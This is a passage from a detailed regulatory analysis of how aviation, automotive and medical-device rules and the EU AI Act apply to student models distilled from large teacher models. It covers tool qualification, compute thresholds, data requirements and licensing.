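| The developer must record how the student's parameters were initialised | The file shows whether the student began with the teacher's weights |
| Training must be reproducible, and stable when labels contain errors | The developer has to train several students and compare them |
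| Test data must be separate from training data and ideally real | Generated scenes can supplement real ones but shouldn't replace them |

The second requirement could rule out a teacher that the developer can access only through another company's online service. If the provider updates or withdraws the model, nobody can reproduce the labels. A downloaded copy avoids this problem.

The third requirement was written for other reasons, but it would help an investigator who suspected a hidden trait, because such traits are much more likely to pass from teacher to student when both models started from the same weights. The fourth requirement would have revealed the wide differences between the student models in Dang and colleagues' study.

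EASA makes an exception to the last requirement for surrogate models, which stand in for a slower, more detailed model. Their test data can come entirely from a high-fidelity model. This makes sense if the original is a physics program or a table whose answers engineers already trust. Applying the exception when the original is a large vision model would be a mistake, because the student would be marked correct when it copied the larger model's errors.

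EASA's guidance also gives some support for choosing a small student model. It allows developers to prefer a simpler model that meets its performance targets, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may handle new data better.

### Whether the teacher needs qualification

In aviation, tool qualification means showing that a development tool is reliable enough for the way engineers use it. EASA asks developers to state what credit they claim for the training environment (its hardware and software) and to qualify it accordingly. Developers claim credit when they rely on a tool instead of making a check that would otherwise be required. For example, engineers don't usually need to qualify a compiler, which turns source code into a program, if they test the program it produces.

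In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI tools used by approved organisations. If people or other tools fully and independently verify the output, the tool may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

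A teacher that labels training data fits this description of a tool, though EASA's paper doesn't mention teachers. Fully verifying Alpamayo 2 Super's 3.7 million training explanations, at two minutes each, would take about 123,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work. Checking a random sample would be much faster, but the paper doesn't say whether that would count as full verification.

A developer could instead leave the teacher's labels out of the safety argument and treat the teacher only as a way to find good parameters. Tests on independent, real data would then show whether the student works. This argument is sound for common situations, but the test data contain few examples of rare ones, so in practice the developer is trusting the teacher to have labelled those correctly. The case for qualifying the teacher is therefore strongest for rare situations, which are also where a large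 teacher is most useful.

By the same reasoning, a critic needs little or no qualification if it only selects clips for people to review and the release decision depends on other tests. But if the developer drops some tests because the critic rates the student's driving as acceptable, the critic is replacing a safety check.

Qualifying a large model for one narrow job is more realistic than trying to qualify it by inspecting its parameters, which nobody could do. The developer could freeze the model's version, specify what the labels must contain and how many errors are tolerable, and test the model on cases that experts have labelled. The developer would have to repeat the tests for every new version.

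### Whether a small model is easier to approve

One of EASA's requirements appears to favour small models strongly. Developers must give a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than it did in development. EASA gives this classic formula as an example:

gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

Here *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that the model could sort into two groups in every possible way. With a million training examples and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives:

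| VC dimension | Largest gap between development and new data |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 23 points |
| 1,000,000 | 83 points |

Only the first limit is of much use. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as its number of parameters, so the limit would be more than 20 points even for one of the 11,000-parameter ACAS X networks. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

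As an alternative, EASA accepts bounds based on a large separate test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test examples, a standard bound limits the gap between the test result and true average performance to about 1.2 points, with the same 5% chance that the bound fails. The limit is the same for a model with 11,000 parameters as for one with 34 billion. So this requirement gives a student little advantage over a large model unless the student is as simple as a short list of rules. Both bounds cover only average performance, so a model could satisfy either and still fail in most rare situations.

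A small model has a clearer advantage when developers try to prove mathematically that it is robust. EASA considers formal methods promising for this, but notes that they seem limited to small regions around individual inputs.

### Why the FAA puts more weight on the finished model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two agencies from the viewpoint of the aircraft industry, where all three work. The FAA starts with models that stop learning before deployment and with low-criticality tasks. Where existing rules don't fit, it agrees with each applicant on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

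The FAA has also criticised a draft industry standard for emphasising the development process over the deployed model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the development data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
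- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

A well-documented training process can still produce a bad model, which is a good reason to want direct evidence about the model itself. In ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each requirement to particular lines of code and check that their tests have exercised all the code. The same coverage check reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

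An opaque teacher seems to matter less under this approach, but it can affect the first item on the list. If the teacher supplied the expected outputs, the developer needs a second set from another source, such as human experts or physical measurements.

Testing the finished model can also miss a trait that appears only in unusual conditions. EASA's process evidence wouldn't reveal the trait either, but it would record which teacher, data and starting weights the developer used, so engineers would know where to look after an incident. Requiring both test results and process evidence seems sensible for a student of a large model.

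### The Collins cruise-level network

The FAA's best-known test case is the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Its developer, the aircraft electronics maker Collins Aerospace, replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computation with a compact neural network. Cofer, who co-wrote the comparison, works at Collins.

Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a job where mistakes would have minor consequences. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper describing:

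- the network's design and the conditions in which it would operate;
- the training data and how Collins had collected them, along with the training procedure and tools;
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

The two sides then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The approval covered the method of showing compliance and did not give permission to install the network in an aircraft. The network also had to meet its full assurance level, even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

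The nearest aviation precedent for teacher-only use is a small network that takes over the job of a conventional algorithm too slow to run on board. Engineers could check the network against that algorithm, as they could with the ACAS X table, but they can't do this with a large vision model. The FAA prefers evidence about the finished model, but even for this small network it asked about data and training as well as test results.

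The case also doesn't show what the FAA would require for more dangerous uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for tasks such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

### Aviation rules still in draft

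EASA and the FAA are helping to write a common standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft that its publishers, SAE International and EUROCAE, described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covered only supervised models that don't learn in service, up to level C. Developers must still start with a conventional analysis of how the function could fail, and they can't use the standard if that analysis calls for level A or B.

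The publishers of ED-324 aimed to finish it in June 2026 but missed that date. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would add is due in June 2027.

The draft and EASA's guidance both set a limit of level C for aircraft, but they differ on ground-based air traffic control systems, which have their own scales. The draft extends to software assurance level 2, while EASA will at first accept only systems up to level 3, which is less demanding. Unless one of them changes, a developer of ground systems could follow the finished standard and still build a system that EASA does not accept.

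EASA has also not finished its binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

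Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules that may need amending, from aircraft design to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

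In June, EASA released a proposed third issue of its guidance for comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, in which the human may be remote or absent. Covering reinforcement learning could give developers a way to seek approval for a student trained on a critic's rewards. Symbolic AI includes systems based on explicit rules, so the new issue may also be useful for some of the readable students that large models help to write.

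### Whether a monitor lowers the requirements

ASTM's approach to checked deployment requires the full assurance level for the monitor and backup, but not for the complex model. This is the main regulatory reason to put a check around a large model. Developers can't assume that EASA will accept this approach, because its guidance forbids reducing the assurance level of items within the machine-learning part of a system.

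Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret this restriction strictly, to mean that the learned part must meet the full requirements of its assigned level and can't be given a lower level just because it is one component of a larger system. But the wording is open to some argument. The restriction applies inside the machine-learning part, whereas a conventional monitor would normally sit outside it, and engineers could assign levels to the two before the restriction applies. EASA also accepts that developers can't always open the "AI black box" completely, and it has separate objectives for reducing the remaining risk. It plans to revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

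Changing the onboard computer can also reopen an approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a new platform requires an analysis of which evidence the developer must produce again. An aircraft maker that certifies a student model now and plans to install the large model when faster chips arrive should expect a largely new approval for the model as well as a review of the hardware.

### Road vehicles

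Countries that follow the 1958 United Nations vehicle agreement approve each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping and took effect in 2021, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and documents with tests of the vehicle on tracks and roads. The audit covers the company's general safety management, and the regulation has no specific requirements for distillation or for models that label training data.

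UN negotiators scheduled a wider regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. Its assessment method uses the same combination of audits and physical tests, along with simulation and monitoring of vehicles in service. The manufacturer has to show that its simulation is credible, so an auditor would have good reason to ask about a teacher model, particularly if that model also supplied the simulator.

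The United States does not require federal approval before a road vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly concern equipment and crash protection, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. A federal framework announced in April 2025 kept mandatory crash reporting and widened exemptions from standards written for human drivers. Federal law allows a company to deploy a large model or a student model without first showing a regulator the model or its training process. Some states require permits, and liability for crashes gives companies a strong reason to test, but neither favours one type of model over the other.

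Carmakers also follow voluntary standards. ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, has the clearest rules on development tools. Engineers first ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or prevent someone from finding one. They then judge how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error:

| Could the tool cause or hide a safety error? | Confidence that the process would prevent or catch it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
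| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Not relevant | 1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | 1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | 2 | Needed |
| Yes | Low | 3 | Needed, with the most demanding methods |

The standard was written for conventional tools, but a teacher can do what the first column describes. As a labeller, it could mislabel a faint pedestrian at the roadside and teach the student the same mistake. As a critic, it could approve driving that reflects that mistake. The teacher's level then depends on the second column. If people check the labels and the student is tested independently on real data, the teacher could be at level 1 for ordinary traffic. Level 3 would be more accurate for events with almost no real test data.

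ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its makers developed it, tests of the tool, and development under a safety standard. For tools at tool confidence level 3 in the most safety-critical work, it recommends the last two most strongly. No company develops a general-purpose model under a car-safety standard, so testing would have to provide most of the evidence. A good record with an earlier version wouldn't help much, since a new version can make different mistakes.

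The standard is more permissive than EASA about run-time checks. Its decomposition rules let a developer divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. A monitor can meet the entire requirement at the highest integrity level, while the function it supervises meets only ordinary quality standards. In principle, this makes it easier to deploy a large model with a run-time monitor in a car than in an aircraft. But showing that the two parts are sufficiently independent is difficult, as with Waymo's validation layer.

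ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a model that misreads a police officer's hand signal. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. It covers data, testing, safety arguments and monitoring in service, and includes a section on confidence in the tools used to develop AI. It is probably the best place for a carmaker to start justifying the use of a large model as a teacher, although following it doesn't amount to legal approval.

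### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence of safety and performance before most higher-risk devices go on sale, and it requires manufacturers to run a quality system. Since February 2026, that system has followed the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality system, with effort in proportion to the risk. A language model that labels a device's training data arguably falls under this rule.

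The teacher matters most when it sets the reference standard, the answers that count as correct when the developer tests a device. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks developers to explain how they established the reference standard and to keep test data independent of training data. The draft has no special rule for labels written by a language model, so a developer would have to justify them like labels from any other source.

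That would be difficult if the labels came from medical reports, which can be wrong. Suppose radiologists' reports were right about a finding 95% of the time (an invented figure) and a language model extracted labels as accurately as GPT-4o did in Kreutzer and colleagues' study. If the reports' errors and the model's errors were independent, only about 94% of the labels would be right about the patient. It is safer to use the language model's labels for training and to base the reference standard on several clinicians' readings of the images or on a later test that settles the diagnosis.

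The FDA can also authorise future changes in advance, under a power that Congress gave it in December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their effects on benefit and risk. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

Such a plan suits a student model with a narrow task. It might allow the manufacturer to retrain an X-ray classifier on new images every six months if the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed, clinician-labelled test set. The plan should name the version of the teacher that labels the images, because replacing the teacher could change the meaning of every label. A plan for a large general-purpose model would be harder to write, since an update can affect abilities that the manufacturer didn't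 intend to change.

In October 2024, FDA officials wrote that the agency had not yet authorised a large language model as a medical device. Early in 2025, the Israeli company Aidoc announced clearance for software that flags possible rib fractures on scans. Aidoc built the software on its own foundation model, a model trained broadly and adapted to particular tasks. The software moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads them all. Broad training therefore doesn't by itself prevent clearance, at least when the output is narrow and a doctor makes the diagnosis, but this clearance is not a precedent for a large model that makes treatment decisions alone.

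Other authorities are still working out how their rules apply. Britain's AI Airlock lets companies and regulators try out existing rules on real products. According to the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, it chose seven candidates from 51 applications for a phase that ended in March 2026. One of the phase's three subjects was the scope of a product's intended purpose, which an earlier pilot had found critical and unresolved. Scope is much harder to define when a large model that can discuss any symptom is deployed directly than when the product is a small classifier for wrist fractures, whose purpose is obvious.

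International guidance covers both the model and its development. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers AI-enabled devices throughout their life. ISO's guidance on managing the risks of machine-learning devices covers data management, unwanted bias, training and testing the trained model. It adds no requirements to the existing risk-management standard, so a manufacturer would have to analyse a teacher's errors under that standard, as it does other sources of risk.

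### How the regimes compare

The table shows how each regime treats the three arrangements. General safety duties still apply where the entry is "No specific rule", so the arrangement is not necessarily permitted.

| Regime | What it examines | Direct deployment of a large model | Teacher-only use | Checked deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA guidance, 2024 | Process and model | Language models left for later; no level A or B | Supervised students at levels C and D; labels must meet quality requirements | Measures for remaining risk; no reduced level within the learned part |
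| Draft ED-324 / ARP6983 | Mainly process | Only supervised models, up to level C | Same limits for the student | Same limits for the learned part |
| FAA | Model first, with supporting evidence on process | Case by case, starting with low-risk jobs | No specific rule for teachers; the Collins network is the nearest precedent | Case by case |
| UN Regulation 157 (lane-keeping) | Company's safety processes and vehicle | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
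| US federal vehicle law | Neither before sale | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| ISO 26262 (voluntary) | Process and product | No specific rule | Tool-confidence rules, if the teacher counts as a tool | An independent monitor can carry the full safety requirement |
| FDA | Process and device | Case by case; harder to define the intended use | No specific rule for teachers; the developer must justify the reference standard | No specific rule |

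## What the EU AI Act and model licences require of the teacher

Most sector regulations have no specific rule for teacher models. The EU's AI Act comes closer to having one because it regulates powerful general-purpose models as well as products that contain AI. A developer also needs permission from the teacher's owner, whose licence may forbid a use that the Act allows.

### The Act's two tracks

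The Act places one set of duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product that an outside body has to assess, or a safety component of one. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep a technical file and logs, test accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after sale.

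The other set applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, on the EU market. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the company to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

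| Arrangement | Who has the high-risk duties | Who has the general-purpose duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct deployment | The product maker, for the system containing the large model | Whoever places the large model on the market, which may be the product maker |
| Teacher-only use | The product maker, for the system containing the student | The teacher's supplier; the product maker too if its student is general-purpose |
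| Checked deployment | The product maker, for the learned model and the check together | The same as above, depending on which model the check supervises |

Adding a run-time monitor doesn't exempt the learned model from the high-risk requirements. Under the Act, a part is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, as with a monitor, or if its failure would endanger people, as with a driving model.

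The Act applies less clearly to a general-purpose teacher that a company builds but never releases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Training the student that goes into a car arguably fits that description. But the Act excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market, a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company could argue that its teacher never leaves that stage, but the argument would be weak if the teacher labels new data for every product release.

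### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply to stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The dates for general-purpose models did not change. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement with fines. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

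Not every product has to meet the high-risk requirements directly. For some, the EU first has to build the requirements into the sector's own law:

| Product | How the high-risk requirements apply | What the amendment changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | Directly | The Commission can limit requirements that device law already covers equally well |
| Machinery | Through machinery law | Moved here from the direct route; matching rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |
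| Aircraft | Through aviation law | More parts of aviation law must take the requirements into account |
| Road vehicles | Through vehicle-approval law | Same route as before |

The amendment sets no date for the aviation and vehicle rules. It lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in all three sectors governed by their own law, provided they set up a framework with safeguards. The Act's data rules will therefore apply in 2028 to a student model that reads X-rays, but will apply to one that drives a car only in whatever form vehicle law adopts.

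If a maker has sold at least one unit of a product before the duties begin, it can keep selling that product afterwards as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches an X-ray classifier in early 2028 could therefore keep selling it unchanged. Retraining the classifier with a different teacher might count as a significant change, though the amendment doesn't mention that case.

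### How the Commission counts compute

The Commission uses two thresholds. Under one of them, it considers a model general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Only computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts towards this threshold.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which includes most of the work that made the model more capable:

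| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- |
| Training the student | Yes |
| Running a teacher to generate private training data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the student starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Training a critic that supplies rewards | No |
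| Testing the student | No |

The annex to the guidelines excludes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", but the compute used to run the teacher can count. If the teacher generates 100 private examples and the developer keeps ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The annex doesn't mention a teacher that only supplies probabilities for existing images, or a critic that only scores the student's attempts. Both probably count, because the general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

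Counting only the student's own training compute makes it look less capable than it may be, since a distilled model can gain abilities that would have taken far more compute to learn alone. This matters little for a product with one narrow job, because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't depend on compute.

### A narrow student of a very large teacher

Suppose a carmaker wants to distil a general-purpose teacher with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens (all the numbers in this example are invented). The Commission's approximation for large language models is:

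training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training the teacher therefore took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The student has 2 billion parameters and trains from scratch on a trillion tokens that the teacher labelled or generated. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so the teacher's work on those tokens adds 2 × the teacher's parameters × tokens.

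| Part of the work | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Cumulative total | 2.1 × 10²³ |

The teacher's labelling takes about 17 times as much computation as the student's training. Counting it would push the student past the 10²³ FLOP threshold, but only computation used for parameter updates counts towards that threshold. The cumulative total, including the labelling, is about 2% of the systemic-risk threshold.

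If the student starts from some of the teacher's layers, the compute that trained those weights also counts, which could bring the total to about 1.22 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't specify how much to count when a student keeps only part of a model. Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than about a third of the original compute. The carmaker's work takes less than 2% of it, so if cutting down the teacher counts as a modification, the carmaker would probably not take on the general-purpose duties.

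The student's capabilities matter more than any of these totals. If it outputs only paths, it doesn't meet the Commission's rule of thumb, because it generates no language, images or video. Even a model that does meet it is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that generates text but can only transcribe speech well. A system that only plays chess or only models the weather also falls outside the rules.

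A student like Alpamayo 2 Edge is harder to classify. It writes explanations and is built on a general-purpose reasoning model, whose training would count towards the 10²³-operation threshold. The Commission's examples include a 2.6-billion-parameter language model, about the size of Edge, that took 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train. A carmaker using such a student would want tests showing that the model can no longer do much besides drive. None of the Commission's examples is a driving model, and the guidelines set no test for how much remaining general ability is too much.

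If one company builds both models, a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines could give a narrow student the same duties as its teacher, including continuous assessment of systemic risk. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from a large training run as the same model, but they name distillation as one of the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw. Their annex also treats a distilled model and its parent as separate when counting compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

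### Teacher-made data under Article 10

*Article 10*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, covers the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider needs suitable procedures for recording where the data came from, how people or software labelled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. It must also check the data for biases and gaps. The data must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people and settings it will be used with, and be as complete and error-free as possible.

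The article has no exception for data from a model, so a teacher's labels must meet the same standard as a person's. If a device maker's teacher often missed expressions of doubt in X-ray reports, as GPT-4o did in a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, the maker would have to identify the weakness and address it. It could, for instance, have radiologists label the uncertain reports. The maker would also have to state that the labels measure what a radiologist wrote, which may differ from the patient's actual condition.

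The Act allows datasets to meet its standard in combination, so a collection made up entirely of simulated emergencies is acceptable if the whole training set suits the product's purpose. It also calls for particular attention to bias when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. That describes a fleet whose critic chooses the recordings for the next round of training, although legislators may have had other systems in mind.

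The teacher's training data probably fall outside Article 10. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and the teacher's data were used to fit the teacher's parameters, not the student's. This argument is much weaker if the student starts with the teacher's weights, because the teacher's data then helped to set the product's parameters. In either case, a developer has good reason to record the teacher's origins, since hidden traits can pass from teacher to student through data that look clean.

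Readable rules may face fewer data requirements. If a language model writes a checklist and nobody fits it to data, the maker could argue that the system involves no training and that Article 10 therefore covers only the test data. This argument would be harder to make for most of the rule-writing methods described earlier, because they use training examples to select rules or weights.

The amended Act also lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, can't do this effectively. Synthetic patient records are a poor substitute for real ones when the model that generated them is the suspected source of the bias. A provider in that position would have a strong case for using real records, subject to the Act's privacy safeguards.

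### What a product maker can learn about a closed teacher

A product maker has to describe its teacher to the authorities. The technical file described in *Annex IV* of the Commission's text must cover any pre-trained systems from other companies, how the maker used them, where the data came from and how it was labelled. But the maker may have little right to information about the teacher.

*Annex XII* of the AI Act lists what the supplier of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. This would be very useful to someone distilling the model, but Article 53 gives the information to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their systems, and a company that only trains a student doesn't integrate the teacher. On that reading,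 the company is entitled only to the public summary of training content. The supplier gives the full technical documentation to the authorities on request.

Article 25, again in the Commission's text, may apply to the teacher's supplier. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company supplying a model that is "used or integrated" in the system. The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of supplies and made breaches punishable by fines. It is debatable whether a teacher is used "in" a system that doesn't contain it. Recital 88, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports including the teacher because it mentions supplies for training, retraining and testing models. But it also describes those supplies as incorporated into the system.

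*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends a narrower duty. It would apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms. This would protect companies that don't know where their models end up, but it would also let the owner of a closed teacher avoid the duty with one clause, unless the owner knew of the high-risk use and had accepted it. The paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which supply AI themselves.

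Where the duty applies, Schnurr would let a maker request more information the more the supply affects the product's risks. A maker whose teacher labels most of the rare cases could therefore reasonably ask about known gaps in the training data, bias tests, conditions in which performance drops, and forthcoming updates. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check secrets the supplier won't disclose, although Article 25 doesn't currently provide for this by itself.

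The Act exempts suppliers of open-source teachers from the documentation duties in Article 53, unless the model poses systemic risk. The maker can test the weights of such a teacher freely, but it may learn less about the training data than a customer of a closed model would. Whether the teacher is open or closed, the maker's best evidence about label quality will usually come from its own tests.

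### Licences

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. An X-ray classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels doesn't obviously compete with ChatGPT. A driving model that can discuss any street scene is more likely to count as competing, particularly if the teacher is a Google model, since Google's parent company also owns Waymo. Because "competing" is vague, a product maker is safer with written permission for its particular use.

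NVIDIA first released Alpamayo's weights for non-commercial use, even though it presented the model as a teacher for carmakers. A carmaker could experiment with distillation but would probably have needed a separate agreement to sell cars with the resulting student. NVIDIA has since adopted terms that allow commercial use. New terms for a later model don't automatically cover labels produced by an earlier one, so a carmaker that started under the old licence may have to label its data again.

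The licence also affects what the supplier must document. A general-purpose model licensed only for non-commercial use doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, because theOmmission doesn't accept such a licence as open-source. A ban on training other models with the outputs would probably disqualify it too, because the Commission allows few restrictions beyond requirements to credit the developer and share changes on similar terms, and proportionate safety limits.

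Breaching a licence could create a safety problem as well as a legal one. If a dispute stopped a maker from distributing new versions of its student model, devices already in hospitals might not receive a correction they need.

### When a hosted teacher changes or disappears

A company that runs a teacher on its own servers can update or withdraw it at any time, subject to its contract. The product maker can then still use the existing labels and the student, but can't reproduce the labels, have the same teacher label new cases, or check how it would have labelled a scene that later led to an accident. The Act requires providers to keep the technical file for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market, and few hosted models are likely to stay available that long.

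The maker therefore needs to save enough evidence while the teacher is still running:

- the exact version, the dates of use and the licence in force at the time;
- every instruction and setting, including any randomness in the outputs;
- the raw outputs, including rejected ones, and the rules for rejecting them;
- the teacher's results on a fixed set of cases that experts have labelled.

The last item lets the maker compare a replacement with the original. Suppose experts have labelled 2,000 scans as healthy or diseased, and the old teacher gets 100 wrong while the new one gets 80 wrong. If they share only 20 of those errors, they disagree on 140 scans, or 7%. The new teacher then makes 60 errors that the old one didn't, and the original safety file doesn't analyse them. Mixing labels from both versions would give the student contradictory examples.

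Retraining with the new teacher may also require a fresh assessment. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance or purpose. A maker can reduce this risk by describing a change of teacher in the first technical file, and the tests that the replacement and the retrained student must pass. If the weights are available and the licence permits, keeping a copy of the original teacher is simpler and lets investigators still run it.
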